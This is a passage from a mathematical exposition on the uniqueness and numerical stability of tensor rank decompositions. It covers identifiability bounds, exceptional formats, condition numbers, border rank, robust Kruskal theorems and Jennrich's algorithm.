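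A tensor format can fail this test and still have a generically unique decomposition. For $8 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2$ tensors with 11 terms, only one equation defines $H$, and its $12 \times 12$ matrix of second derivatives never has rank above 10. Chiantini and colleagues prove generic uniqueness in this case with a separate criterion, which they needed for 973 formats.

### How high the rank can go

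Strassen proved in 1983 that for odd $n$ the decomposition of an $n \times n \times n$ tensor is generically unique up to rank $n^3/(3n-2) - n$. This bound grows like $n^2/3$, whereas Kruskal's grows like $3n/2$.

Chiantini and Ottaviani proved a bound for third-order tensors of any dimensions $a \le b \le c$. If $2^\alpha$ and $2^\beta$ are the largest powers of two that do not exceed $a$ and $b$, then for each rank up to $2^{\alpha+\beta-2}$, almost all tensors of that rank have only one decomposition. The proof splits one dimension into two parts, divides the rank-one terms between them, and repeats until the blocks are small. For $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensors, the bound is only 16, but using the same splitting method and checking the final blocks by computer raises it to 32.

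Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2013), in *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors*, extended Strassen's bound to even $n$ and to unequal dimensions. For $4 \le a \le b \le c$, they proved generic uniqueness up to rank $abc/(a+b+c-2) - c$. They also developed an induction that adds one index at a time and keeps nearly the same fraction of the parameter limit. It works especially well for $2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2$ tensors, which describe mixture models for binary data. Starting from a two-hour computer check for order 12, the induction proves generic uniqueness for all higher orders $m$ up to $4095/4096$ of the limit $2^m/(m+1)$. With 20 binary variables, that allows up to 49,920 classes, compared with about 500 under the earlier theorem by Allman and colleagues.

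In 2014, Chiantini and colleagues checked by computer that almost all tensors of rank up to the largest integer below the parameter limit have only one decomposition, for every format with at most 15,000 entries apart from a short list of known exceptions. They tested 75,993 formats, including all cubes up to $24 \times 24 \times 24$ except $4 \times 4 \times 4$. For $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensors, the check covers ranks up to 35.

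A computer check of this kind covers only finitely many formats. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non Defectivity to Identifiability*, showed how to derive identifiability from theorems about the dimensions of secant varieties, which mathematicians have studied for over a century. Massarenti and Mella (2024), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, improved the result. For tensors, the improved version is that decompositions into $r$ terms are generically unique if $r+1$ terms are still within the parameter limit and the $(r+1)$-th secant variety is not defective. The theorem also holds for other varieties if the tangent space at a general point touches the variety only at isolated points. Smooth varieties, such as the set of rank-one tensors, satisfy this condition.

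The proof assumes that general sums of $r$ terms have a second decomposition and derives a contradiction. Under this assumption, the rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces lie in $H$ form curves or larger sets. By moving along these sets, Massarenti and Mella show that $H$ must overlap the tangent space at one further general term. The $r+1$ tangent spaces then span too few dimensions, so by Terracini's lemma the $(r+1)$-th secant variety is defective, which contradicts the hypothesis.

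Lickteig had proved that $n \times n \times n$ tensors have no defective secant varieties unless $n = 3$. For $n = 10$, the rank-one tensors form a variety of dimension 27 in a projective space of dimension 999. The theorem requires $27(r+1) + r \le 999$, or equivalently $28(r+1) \le 1000$, so it covers $r$ up to 34. For every $n \ge 4$, the theorem covers $r$ up to one less than the integer part of $n^3/(3n-2)$.

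| Result for $n \times n \times n$ tensors | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal's theorem | 14 | 149 |
| Power-of-two bound (2011) | 16 | 1,024 |
| Strassen's bound, extended to even $n$ (2013) | 25 | 3,255 |
| Splitting with computer-checked blocks (2011) | 32 | – |
| Derivation from non-defectivity (2024) | 34 | 3,354 |
| Computer check of each format (2014) | 35 | – |
| Parameter limit | 35.7 | 3,355.7 |

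### The exceptions

The general theorem stops one rank short of the computer check. For $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensors, it covers ranks up to five and cannot be extended to six. Although six is below the parameter limit of 6.4, Chiantini and Ottaviani proved that a general tensor of rank six has two decompositions. They were particularly interested in this format because of models of evolution, in which the four values of an index stand for the four nucleotides of DNA.

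Six terms have 60 parameters, fewer than the 64 entries of the tensor, and the secant variety is not defective, so the number of decompositions is finite. However, $H$ contains the tangent spaces along an entire curve of rank-one tensors through all six terms. Angelini (2018), in *On complex and real identifiability of tensors*, explains why this leads to two decompositions. The curve is an elliptic normal curve, a smooth curve of genus one, and spans an 11-dimensional projective space that contains the tensor. A general point of that space is a sum of six points of the curve in exactly two ways. A similar curve in ordinary three-dimensional space is the intersection of two general quadric surfaces, and exactly two lines through a general point meet that curve twice.

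The following table lists the known exceptions below the parameter limit, apart from the unbalanced formats described next. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) gives the number of decompositions for each. The count of six in the third row comes from a numerical method that is correct with probability one.

| Format | Terms | Decompositions of a general tensor |
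|---|---|---|
| $4 \times 4 \times 3$ | 5 | infinitely many |
| $4 \times 4 \times 4$ | 6 | 2 |
| $6 \times 6 \times 3$ | 8 | 6 |
| $n \times n \times 2 \times 2$ | $2n-1$ | infinitely many |
| $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2$ | 5 | 2 |

An $a \times b \times c$ format is unbalanced if $c > ab - a - b + 2$. Uniqueness can then fail once the number of terms reaches $ab - a - b + 2$. For example, the slices of a nine-term $3 \times 5 \times 10$ tensor along the last index span a nine-dimensional space of $3 \times 5$ matrices. Up to scale, that space contains 15 matrices of rank one. Any nine of these give a decomposition, so the tensor has 5,005 decompositions.

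Nobody has proved that the list of exceptions is complete for formats with more than 15,000 entries, though Chiantini and colleagues conjecture that it is. For symmetric tensors, whose entries do not depend on the order of the indices, the list is complete. Here every term has the form $a^{\otimes d}$, possibly with a weight, and the parameter limit is $\binom{n+d-1}{d}/n$. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, finished the proof that, for every order $d \ge 3$, decompositions are generically unique at all ranks strictly below this limit, with three exceptions:

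- order six, dimension three, rank nine;
- order four, dimension four, rank eight;
- order three, dimension six, rank nine.

In each of these cases a general tensor has exactly two decompositions, again because of an elliptic curve. Several earlier summaries left out the order-three case because they combined correct theorems but dropped the assumption $d \ge 4$ from some of them. Vannieuwenhoven noticed the problem when a computer test failed unexpectedly, and he and his two coauthors later learned that Ranestad and Voisin had already proved the exception.

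### Real factors

Most of these theorems are about complex tensors, while data are usually real, but generic uniqueness over the complex numbers implies generic uniqueness over the real numbers. Two different real decompositions of a tensor are also two different complex ones, so uniqueness can fail only for lists of factors in the complex exceptional set. A non-zero polynomial vanishes on that set, and it cannot vanish at every real list of factors, so almost every real list avoids the set.

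A real tensor can have a unique complex decomposition whose terms are not real. Let $z = (1, i)$ and let $\bar z = (1, -i)$ be its complex conjugate. The tensor $z^{\otimes 3} + \bar z^{\otimes 3}$ has only real entries, and by Kruskal's theorem this sum is its only decomposition into two terms. It therefore has complex rank two but needs at least three real terms. A theorem about generic complex tensors of rank $r$ applies to real data only if the data are a sum of $r$ real terms.

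When complex uniqueness fails, real uniqueness may hold for some tensors and fail for others. Angelini describes three open sets of real $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensors of complex rank six. Each tensor in these sets has two complex decompositions, and one, both or neither of them is real, depending on the set. If neither is real, the real rank is above six. A sum of six real Gaussian terms has at least one real decomposition by construction, and has a second with positive probability. The sizes of the three sets were an open problem when Angelini wrote. By contrast, if a general tensor has infinitely many complex decompositions, there is no open set of real tensors with a unique real decomposition.

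### Particular tensors and the region near the exceptions

Chiantini and colleagues illustrate the gap between generic and specific identifiability with a deliberately naive test that classifies a decomposition as unique if it has fewer terms than the parameter limit. For random terms in a format without exceptions, the result is correct with probability one. But the test also classifies decompositions whose terms share a vector as unique, including $a \otimes a \otimes a + b \otimes b \otimes a$, which is not.

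The tangent-space test can certify a given decomposition if the tensor is a smooth point of the secant variety. Smoothness is hard to check because, as *On the strong base locus of a projective variety* (2026) notes, the singular points of secant varieties are not known in general. Chiantini and colleagues did this check for a specific $5 \times 5 \times 5$ tensor of rank seven, one more than the highest rank Kruskal's theorem covers.

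For tensors of higher order, merging indices lets Kruskal's condition cover more cases. The 2016 paper by Chiantini and colleagues includes a $6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2$ tensor with 18 terms. Its five Kruskal ranks add up to 20, but the higher-order inequality requires 40. Merging the indices of sizes 5 and 4, and those of sizes 6 and 3, gives a $20 \times 18 \times 2$ tensor. The factor matrices for the merged indices are Khatri–Rao products, in which each column is the tensor product of the corresponding columns of the original matrices. The Kruskal ranks are now 18, 18 and 2, which add up to the required 38. Chiantini and colleagues prove that merging works for almost all lists of factors, as long as the number of terms is within the range Kruskal's inequality allows for the merged format.

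A list of factors can be outside the exceptional set but very close to it. The computer proofs give no information about this distance. For $n = 10$ and $r = 35$, they show that a determinant of degree 1,960 in the factor entries is not identically zero, using arithmetic modulo 127, where "close to zero" has no meaning.

The region near a set of measure zero can contain almost all of the probability. Consider a $35 \times 35 \times 2$ tensor with 35 terms and real Gaussian factors. By Kruskal's theorem, its decomposition is unique with probability one, since no two of the 35 vectors in the plane are parallel. But these vectors define 35 random lines through the origin, and the probability that every two lines are at least one degree apart is $(1 - 35/180)^{34}$, or about 0.0006. Nearly every such tensor therefore has two terms whose vectors in the plane are within one degree of parallel.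 Making those two vectors exactly parallel changes the tensor by less than two percent of the size of one term, and that pair then has the rotation problem again.

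## When does uniqueness survive noise?

A decomposition can be unique and still be impossible to recover from measured data, even if it has only two terms. For $\theta \neq 0$, let

$$T = \tfrac12 (1,\theta)^{\otimes 3} + \tfrac12 (1,-\theta)^{\otimes 3}.$$

The two vectors are linearly independent, so the three Kruskal ranks add up to the required $6$ and the decomposition is unique. The entry $T_{111}$ is $1$, the three entries $T_{122}$, $T_{212}$ and $T_{221}$ are $\theta^2$, and the other four are zero.

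Suppose that a measurement error changes the single entry $T_{222}$ from $0$ to $\eta$. If the new tensor is $w(1,a)^{\otimes 3} + w'(1,b)^{\otimes 3}$, then matching entries gives

$$w + w' = 1, \quad wa + w'b = 0, \quad wa^2 + w'b^2 = \theta^2, \quad wa^3 + w'b^3 = \eta .$$

Both slopes satisfy $x^2 = (a+b)x - ab$. Adding the two versions of this equation with weights $w$ and $w'$ gives $ab = -\theta^2$. Multiplying by $x$ first and then adding gives $a + b = \eta/\theta^2$.

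With $\theta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the slopes change from $0.01$ and $-0.01$ to about $1$ and $-0.0001$, and the weights change from one half each to about $0.0001$ and $0.9999$. The new decomposition also satisfies Kruskal's condition, so it is the only decomposition of the measured tensor. When $\theta = 1$, the same error only changes the slopes from $\pm 1$ to $1.00005$ and $-0.99995$.

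### The condition number

To measure this sensitivity, write $T = p_1 + \dots + p_r$ with rank-one terms $p_i$. Let $T'$ be a nearby tensor of the same rank, with terms $p'_i$ close to the $p_i$. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest value that the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \|p'_i - p_i\|^2}}{\|T' - T\|}$$

can approach as $T'$ tends to $T$. Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, use the formula

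$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(U)}, \qquad U = [\,U_1 \; U_2 \cdots U_r\,],$$

where the columns of $U_i$ are an orthonormal basis of the tangent space at $p_i$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. If a vector $x$ lists small changes in the terms, the tensor changes by $Ux$, which is at least $\sigma_{\min}(U)$ times as long as $x$.

The computer proofs of generic uniqueness use the span of the same tangent spaces. They only have to show that the smallest singular value is not zero, whereas the condition number depends on its size. In the opening example, $\kappa$ is approximately $1/(2\sqrt2\,\theta^3)$ when $\theta$ is small, or about 350,000 for $\theta = 0.01$. For $\theta = 1$, the two vectors are orthogonal and $\kappa = 1$.

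The condition number is accurate only for very small errors. With $\theta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 10^{-8}$, the weights become $0.4975$ and $0.5025$, as $\kappa$ predicts. For $\eta = 0.0001$, $\kappa$ predicts that the terms move by 35, but they move by about $0.7$. The definition also covers only errors that leave the rank unchanged. A finite condition number does not imply uniqueness, because it describes only one decomposition and its immediate neighbours. A general $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor of rank six has two decompositions, each with a finite condition number.

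### Border rank

Measurement error usually raises the rank of a tensor, so analysts look for the closest tensor of rank $r$. The singular value decomposition provides one for matrices, but there may be none for tensors of order three or higher. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest $r$ for which tensors of rank at most $r$ come arbitrarily close to it. The rank-three tensor $a \otimes a \otimes b + a \otimes b \otimes a + b \otimes a \otimes a$ has border rank two, because the sum of two huge rank-one terms that nearly cancel can come arbitrarily close to it. It therefore has no closest rank-two tensor.

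Bini, Capovani, Lotti and Romani gave an example in 1979 of rank-five tensors converging to a tensor of rank six. In *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, de Silva and Lim proved that in every third-order format with all dimensions at least two, the real tensors without a best rank-two approximation include an open set. A random tensor therefore has a positive probability of being one of them. No real $2 \times 2 \times 2$ tensor of rank three has a best rank-two approximation. Changing the norm does not help, since limits of rank-$r$ tensors can have higher rank under every norm.

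If third-order tensors of rank two converge to a tensor of higher rank, de Silva and Lim show that the limit has rank exactly three and the form

$$x_1 \otimes x_2 \otimes y_3 + x_1 \otimes y_2 \otimes x_3 + y_1 \otimes x_2 \otimes x_3 ,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are linearly independent for each $i$. For larger ranks the jump can be arbitrarily large. At least two terms must grow without bound whenever the rank jumps. If all the terms stayed bounded, some subsequence of them would converge, and the limit would have rank at most $r$. If only one term grew, nothing could cancel it and the sum would grow too. A bound on the length of the factors therefore guarantees that a best approximation exists.

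The opening example is close to tensors of this kind. For a small $\delta > 0$, changing the three entries that equal $\theta^2$ to $-\delta$ and $T_{222}$ to $2\delta^{3/2}$ turns the equations for the slopes into $ab = \delta$ and $a + b = -2\sqrt\delta$, so the two slopes coincide. Two terms with the same slope would merge into one, and one term cannot produce the new entries. The new tensor has rank three and border rank two. With $\theta = 0.01$, an error just above $\sqrt3\,\theta^2$, or about $0.00017$, is enough to reach such a tensor.

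### Random factors and random tensors

The average condition number depends on whether we draw the factors or the tensor itself at random. In *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018) proved that when the factors have independent standard normal entries, the average is infinite for every $n_1 \times n_2 \times 2$ format with two or more terms. In a simulation of $7 \times 7 \times 2$ tensors with seven such terms, the condition number exceeded $10^4$ with probability 10% and $4 \cdot 10^5$ with probability 1%.

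The average condition number is infinite when the third vectors lie in a plane, because two terms with parallel third vectors have the rotation problem. When the angle $\varphi$ between these vectors is small, the condition number is at least of order $1/\varphi$. In the plane, the probability of an angle below $\varphi$ is proportional to $\varphi$, so the average is infinite because the integral of $1/\varphi$ diverges at zero. In $n$ dimensions the probability is proportional to $\varphi^{n-1}$, so for $n \ge 3$ near-parallel pairs are too rare to make the average infinite. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven conjecture that the average is finite if all three dimensions are at least three and the rank is not too high.

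Beltrán and colleagues draw random tensors of rank at most $r$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-\|T\|^2/2}$. Under this distribution, the average condition number is infinite for rank two in every format of order three or higher. It is also infinite for a higher rank $r$ if every dimension is at least three and decompositions are generically unique both with $r$ terms in the given format and with $r-2$ terms in the format with each dimension reduced by two. The computer checks by Chiantini and colleagues establish generic uniqueness for $8 \times 8 \times 8$ tensors up to rank 23, so the result covers $10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensors up to rank 25. As the dimensions grow, it covers almost all ranks up to the parameter limit.

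A change of variables shows where the infinity comes from. An average over tensors becomes an integral over lists of terms if we weight each list by how much adding its terms locally stretches or shrinks volume. This weight is the product of the singular values of $U$. Multiplying it by $\kappa$ removes the smallest singular value, and the product of the others is bounded. Lists with terms below any given size thus contribute only a finite amount. The infinity therefore comes from lists with huge terms that nearly cancel, leaving a sum of moderate size. Gaussian factors seldom produce such lists because terms that large require very long vectors.

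The average condition number can be infinite even when most tensors are well conditioned. For example, a quantity that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t$ for every $t \ge 1$ has an infinite average but a median of $2$.

The directions of the terms can also be much less sensitive to noise than their sizes. Beltrán and colleagues define an angular condition number that measures changes only in the normalised terms $p_i/\|p_i\|$. They prove that its average is finite for random tensors of rank two and, based on experiments, conjecture the same for higher ranks. In the opening example with $\theta = 0.01$, the angular condition number is about 12,000, while the condition number for the full terms is 350,000. The slopes move by about $\eta/(2\theta^2)$ and the weights by about $\eta/(4\theta^3)$. An algorithm could therefore find the directions first and then solve a linear least-squares problem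 for the sizes. The sizes would still be uncertain, but only within a linear problem for which reliable methods exist.

Researchers often test decomposition algorithms on tensors built from random factors. Beltrán and colleagues warn that these tests are heavily biased towards well-conditioned tensors, and recommend reporting the condition numbers of the test cases. They regard random tensors as closer to practical problems than tensors built from random factors. That is less clear when a physical process builds the data from factors. In fluorescence measurements, for example, a distribution over spectra is the more natural model. But real spectra may resemble one another far more than independent Gaussian vectors do, so tests with Gaussian factors may be too optimistic there as well.

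### Unstable algorithms

An algorithm can lose accuracy even when the decomposition is well conditioned. Many fast methods, including simultaneous diagonalisation, reduce the tensor to a pair of matrices called a pencil. If the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, and so are those of $B$, a typical version for $r$ terms works as follows.

1. Combine the slices of $T$ along the third index in two ways. This replaces each $c_i$ by a vector $z_i$ with two coordinates.
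2. Restrict the first two indices to the spans of the $a_i$ and the $b_i$. The two combinations become $r \times r$ matrices $S_1 = X D_1 Y^T$ and $S_2 = X D_2 Y^T$ with diagonal $D_1$ and $D_2$.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of $S_1 S_2^{-1} = X D_1 D_2^{-1} X^{-1}$. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the eigenvectors are the columns of $X$ up to scale, and they determine the $a_i$.
4. Solve a linear system to find the remaining part of each term.

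Pencil-based algorithms can be unstable even when every step uses a numerically stable method. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018) proved in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* that, if every dimension is above $r+1$, every such algorithm is unstable on some open set of rank-$r$ tensors. The algorithm's error can exceed the unavoidable error by an arbitrarily large factor. The theorem covers a standard routine in Tensorlab, a software package for tensors.

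The problem is the first step, because two well-separated vectors can have almost parallel projections. Take two terms with $a_1 \perp a_2$ and $b_1 \perp b_2$, all of unit length, and let

$$c_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 0, 1, 0), \qquad c_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi, -\cos\varphi, -\sin\varphi).$$

These vectors are orthogonal too, so the tensor has condition number $1$, the best possible. An algorithm that keeps only the first two coordinates of the third index works with two vectors at an angle $\varphi$. The condition number of the smaller tensor is $1/\sqrt{1-\cos\varphi}$, or about 1.4 million for $\varphi = 10^{-6}$. Rounding errors near $10^{-16}$ can then grow to about $10^{-10}$, and they can grow more if $\varphi$ is smaller.

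If the combinations of slices are chosen at random, this coincidence is unlikely for two terms but becomes more likely as the number of terms grows. The smallest angle between any two of $r$ random directions in the plane is typically of order $1/r^2$. Beltrán and colleagues prove a matching bound for $n_1 \times n_2 \times 2$ tensors with Gaussian third vectors and arbitrary fixed $a_i$ and $b_i$. For large $r$, the condition number exceeds $\alpha r^2$ with probability at least about $1 - e^{-1/(\sqrt2\pi\alpha)}$. With 35 terms, the condition number has at least about a 20% chance of exceeding 1,225, even if the $a_i$ and the $b_i$ are orthonormal.

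In simulations with 15 random terms, *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* likewise reports large condition numbers far more often when the third dimension is two than when it is larger. Random decompositions typically lose a few digits of accuracy, which may be acceptable if the data have many accurate digits. The theorem also does not rule out useful error bounds for tensors that avoid the bad sets.

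### A robust version of Kruskal's theorem

Condition numbers describe small errors around one decomposition, but a guarantee for measured data must also rule out very different decompositions that fit about as well. Bhaskara and colleagues provide such a guarantee in their paper on the uniqueness of tensor decompositions by replacing Kruskal rank with robust Kruskal rank. For a threshold $\tau$, the robust Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest $k$ such that every $k$ columns have smallest singular value at least $1/\tau$, and are therefore linearly independent by a definite margin.

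Let $T$ have $r$ terms and factor matrices $A$, $B$, $C$, with columns of length at most $\rho_A$, $\rho_B$, $\rho_C$. Suppose that their robust Kruskal ranks for thresholds $\tau_A$, $\tau_B$, $\tau_C$ satisfy

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2r + 2 .$$

Consider any rival matrices $A'$, $B'$, $C'$ with $r$ columns each, of length at most $\rho'_A$, $\rho'_B$, $\rho'_C$. For every $\varepsilon'$ between $0$ and $1$, let

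$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon'}{r^6\, \vartheta(\tau_A,\rho_A,\rho'_A,n_A)\, \vartheta(\tau_B,\rho_B,\rho'_B,n_B)\, \vartheta(\tau_C,\rho_C,\rho'_C,n_C)} ,$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$, $n_C$ are the dimensions of the tensor and $\vartheta$ is a fixed polynomial. If the rival tensor is within $\varepsilon$ of $T$, then there are a single permutation matrix $\Pi$ and diagonal matrices $\Lambda_A$, $\Lambda_B$, $\Lambda_C$ such that

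$$\|A' - A\Pi\Lambda_A\| \le \varepsilon', \qquad \|\Lambda_A\Lambda_B\Lambda_C - I\| \le \varepsilon' ,$$

and the first inequality also holds for $B$ and $C$. The diagonal matrices allow scale to move between the vectors of one term, while the second inequality keeps the total scale of each term nearly fixed.

The theorem assumes nothing about the Kruskal ranks of the other decomposition. It also applies when that decomposition has fewer than $r$ terms, since we can add columns of zeros. But a zero column can't be close to any column of $A$, so for small $\varepsilon'$ no bounded decomposition with fewer than $r$ terms is within $\varepsilon$ of $T$. Kruskal's original theorem doesn't give this minimum distance.

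### Why the errors do not multiply

Kruskal's proof compares the ranks of combinations of slices. With noise, even a tiny error can give such a combination full rank, so Bhaskara and colleagues count the singular values above a threshold instead. A term with a coefficient just above the threshold could cancel against several terms just below it, so they introduce a second, much smaller threshold and treat the coefficients between the two separately. This step shows that each of $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$ also has a high robust Kruskal rank, with a threshold that is polynomial in the original parameters. It also shows that at least $k-1$ columns of $C$ lie close to the span of any $k-1$ columns of $C'$, where $k = k_C$.

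The classical permutation lemma then passes from spans of $k-1$ columns to spans of $k-2$, and so on down to single columns. Each step intersects larger spans, and a vector close to two spans may be further from their intersection. Bhaskara and colleagues estimate that a direct adaptation would lose a factor of $\tau n$ per step. With $n = k = 10$ and $\tau = 10$, the eight steps from nine-dimensional spans to lines would multiply the error by $10^{16}$. In general $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the error in the data would have to be exponentially small in $n$.

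The proof measures distances only to the largest spans and uses counting for the steps in between. For example, a $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor with five terms in general position has $k = 4$. For each triple of columns of $C'$, exactly three columns of $C$ lie close to its span, because four well-conditioned columns cannot all lie near a three-dimensional space.

Fix a pair of columns of $C'$. The pair belongs to three triples, each with a set of three nearby columns of $C$, so there are nine memberships in total. A column of $C$ shared by two of these sets must be close to the plane spanned by the pair, and at most two columns of $C$ can be that close to a plane. If only one column were shared, it would contribute at most three memberships and the other four columns at most one each, for a total of at most seven. Nine memberships therefore require two shared columns, each in all three sets.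 Hence the pair has exactly two matching columns of $C$, each close to the span of every triple that contains the pair.

The same count works for a single column of $C'$. It belongs to four pairs, each with two matching columns, so there are eight memberships. At most one column of $C$ can be close to a line, and eight memberships among five columns require one column that belongs to all four sets. That column is close to the span of every triple that contains the chosen column of $C'$, with the original error. One more estimate shows that it is close to the line spanned by the chosen column, with the error multiplied by $4n\tau\rho$, where $\rho$ bounds the column lengths and $\tau$ is now the threshold for $C'$. Bhaskara and colleagues carry out this argument for general $k$ by counting in a family of overlapping sets called a sunflower. They then show that the matchings for $A$, $B$ and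 $C$ agree.

### The guarantee for the opening example

In the opening example, we can divide the weight of one half equally among the three vectors of each term. The smallest singular value of each factor matrix is then $2^{1/6}\theta$, so the robust Kruskal ranks are two for $\tau = 2^{-1/6}/\theta$. All the factors, including those of the decomposition after the error, have length at most one. The constants in the proof by Bhaskara and colleagues give a tolerance of about

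$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon'\,\theta^{18}}{200{,}000} .$$

For $\theta = 0.01$, the tolerance is $5 \cdot 10^{-42}\,\varepsilon'$, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The error of $0.0001$ is much larger than this tolerance, so the failure does not contradict the theorem.

The guarantee is also very pessimistic. The weights change by about $\eta/(4\theta^3)$, so errors in $T_{222}$ much smaller than $\theta^3 = 10^{-6}$ barely change them. If that entry were an average over $N$ samples with error $1/\sqrt N$, determining the weights to within $0.01$ would take about $6 \cdot 10^{14}$ samples, while the theorem would require more than $10^{86}$.

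The robust theorem is useful because it shows how the tolerance changes across a family of problems. If $\theta = 1/n$, the tolerance shrinks only polynomially in $n$, whereas for $\theta = 2^{-n}$ it shrinks exponentially. Kruskal's original theorem gives the same result for both families. To apply the robust theorem, an analyst must know or assume a bound on $\tau$, unless the bound follows from a random perturbation of the factors.

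### Samples and running time

Inverse-polynomial noise tolerance matters most in statistics, where tensors are estimated by averaging over samples. In a topic model where each document has one hidden topic, the words are independent draws from that topic's distribution. The joint probabilities of $\ell$ words then form a tensor of order $\ell$ with one term per topic. With $N$ documents the sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt N$, so polynomially many documents are enough to bring it within the tolerance.

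Bhaskara and colleagues prove this for $R$ topics if each has probability above some $\gamma > 0$ and the matrix of word distributions has robust Kruskal rank at least $2R/\ell + 1$. Earlier methods required all $R$ distributions to be linearly independent, so $R$ could not exceed the number $n$ of different words. With three words per document, the robust theorem allows up to $R = \tfrac32 n - 1$, and longer documents allow more topics. If the robust Kruskal rank is at least $\delta R$ for a constant $\delta$, documents of $\lceil 2/\delta \rceil + 1$ words are enough.

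The number of samples is polynomial only when $\ell$ is fixed. The proof for higher orders merges two indices at a time, and the error in the merged factors must be roughly the square of the error allowed in the separate ones, so the bound contains an exponent of $2^\ell$. For $\delta = \tfrac12$, five words suffice, but the exponent is already 32. Some mixtures of Gaussians in the plane require exponentially many samples.

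A similar result holds for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and each observation depends only on the current state. Speech recognisers often use such models with far more states than features. Polynomially many sequences of seven consecutive observations determine the model if the robust Kruskal rank of the observation matrix is at least half the number of states, no state is too rare, and the transition matrix is well conditioned. Allman and colleagues had proved generic identifiability under weaker conditions, but the robust result has an explicit condition and applies to finite samples.

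These sample bounds do not come with a fast algorithm. The method of Bhaskara and colleagues rearranges the noisy tensor into a matrix in three ways, one for each index. The leading $r$ singular vectors of each matrix span an $r$-dimensional space. If some bounded $r$-term tensor is within $\varepsilon$ of the data, then another has all its factors in these three spaces and is within $4\varepsilon$. The algorithm tries every combination of factors from a fine grid over each space and finds a tensor within $5\varepsilon$ of the data.

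This search works without any assumption about Kruskal rank. The robust theorem is needed only to show that the factors found are close to the true ones. Each grid has about $(r\rho^2/\varepsilon)^r$ points, where $\rho$ bounds the length of the factors, and the algorithm must choose $3r$ vectors. The running time is therefore polynomial in the dimensions but exponential in $r^2$, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For ten terms, factors of length at most one and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are about $10^{30}$ candidates for each vector and $10^{900}$ combinations. Sivan's algorithm avoids this search under Kruskal's condition, but it needs the exact tensor.

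## What does a small random perturbation of the factors guarantee?

The robust version of Kruskal's theorem applies only if the factors are a known distance from linear dependence. Smoothed analysis derives that distance from random noise in the factors. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why algorithms with very bad worst cases, such as the simplex method for linear programs, work well in practice. In the smoothed model of Bhaskara and colleagues, an adversary chooses the factors, and Gaussian noise of variance $\rho^2/n$ is added to every coordinate, where each vector has $n$ coordinates. The perturbed factors form a tensor $\tilde T$ of order $\ell$ with $R$ terms and factor matrices $A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(\ell)}$. The algorithm receives $\tilde T + E$, where $E$ is the measurement error, and must return the terms of $\tilde T$.

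With $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, a typical coordinate moves by about $0.01$ and a whole vector by about $0.1$. If the adversary picks the same vector twice, the two copies end up about $0.14$ apart.

One could instead add noise to the entries of the tensor. Vijayaraghavan thinks this version is unlikely to be easy, because an algorithm for it would probably also approximate worst-case tensors well. Noise in the factors suits problems in which each factor is a parameter, such as the mean of one mixture component. This noise is an assumption about how the data arose, and the analyst usually cannot enforce it. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* that, in many learning problems, adding noise to the samples does not have the same effect as perturbing the parameters.

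### Jennrich's algorithm

The main smoothed theorems rely on simultaneous diagonalisation, or Jennrich's algorithm, which is the pencil method described earlier with random combinations of slices. It decomposes a third-order tensor $T = \sum_i u_i \otimes v_i \otimes w_i$ if the $u_i$ are linearly independent, the $v_i$ are too, and no two $w_i$ are parallel. Let $U$ and $V$ be the matrices with columns $u_i$ and $v_i$. Combining the slices with weights from two random vectors $a$ and $b$ gives $M_a = U D_a V^T$ and $M_b = U D_b V^T$, where $D_a$ and $D_b$ are diagonal with entries $w_i \cdot a$ and $w_i \cdot b$. The eigenvectors of $M_a M_b^{-1}$ are the $u_i$, with eigenvalues $(w_i \cdot a)/(w_i \cdot b)$. The eigenvectors of $(M_b^{-1} M_a)^T$ are the $v_i$, with the same eigenvalues, so matching the eigenvalues pairs each $u_i$ with its $v_i$. Solving a linear system then gives the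 $w_i$. If $M_b$ is not invertible, its pseudoinverse $M_b^\dagger$, which inverts it on the subspace where an inverse exists, replaces $M_b^{-1}$.

For example, let $u_1 = (1,0)$, $u_2 = (1,1)$, $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1)$, $w_1 = (1,1)$ and $w_2 = (1,2)$. With $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$ in place of random vectors,

$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_a M_b^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

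The eigenvalues are $1$ and $\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ were parallel, the eigenvalues would be equal and every vector would be an eigenvector, so the rotation problem would return.

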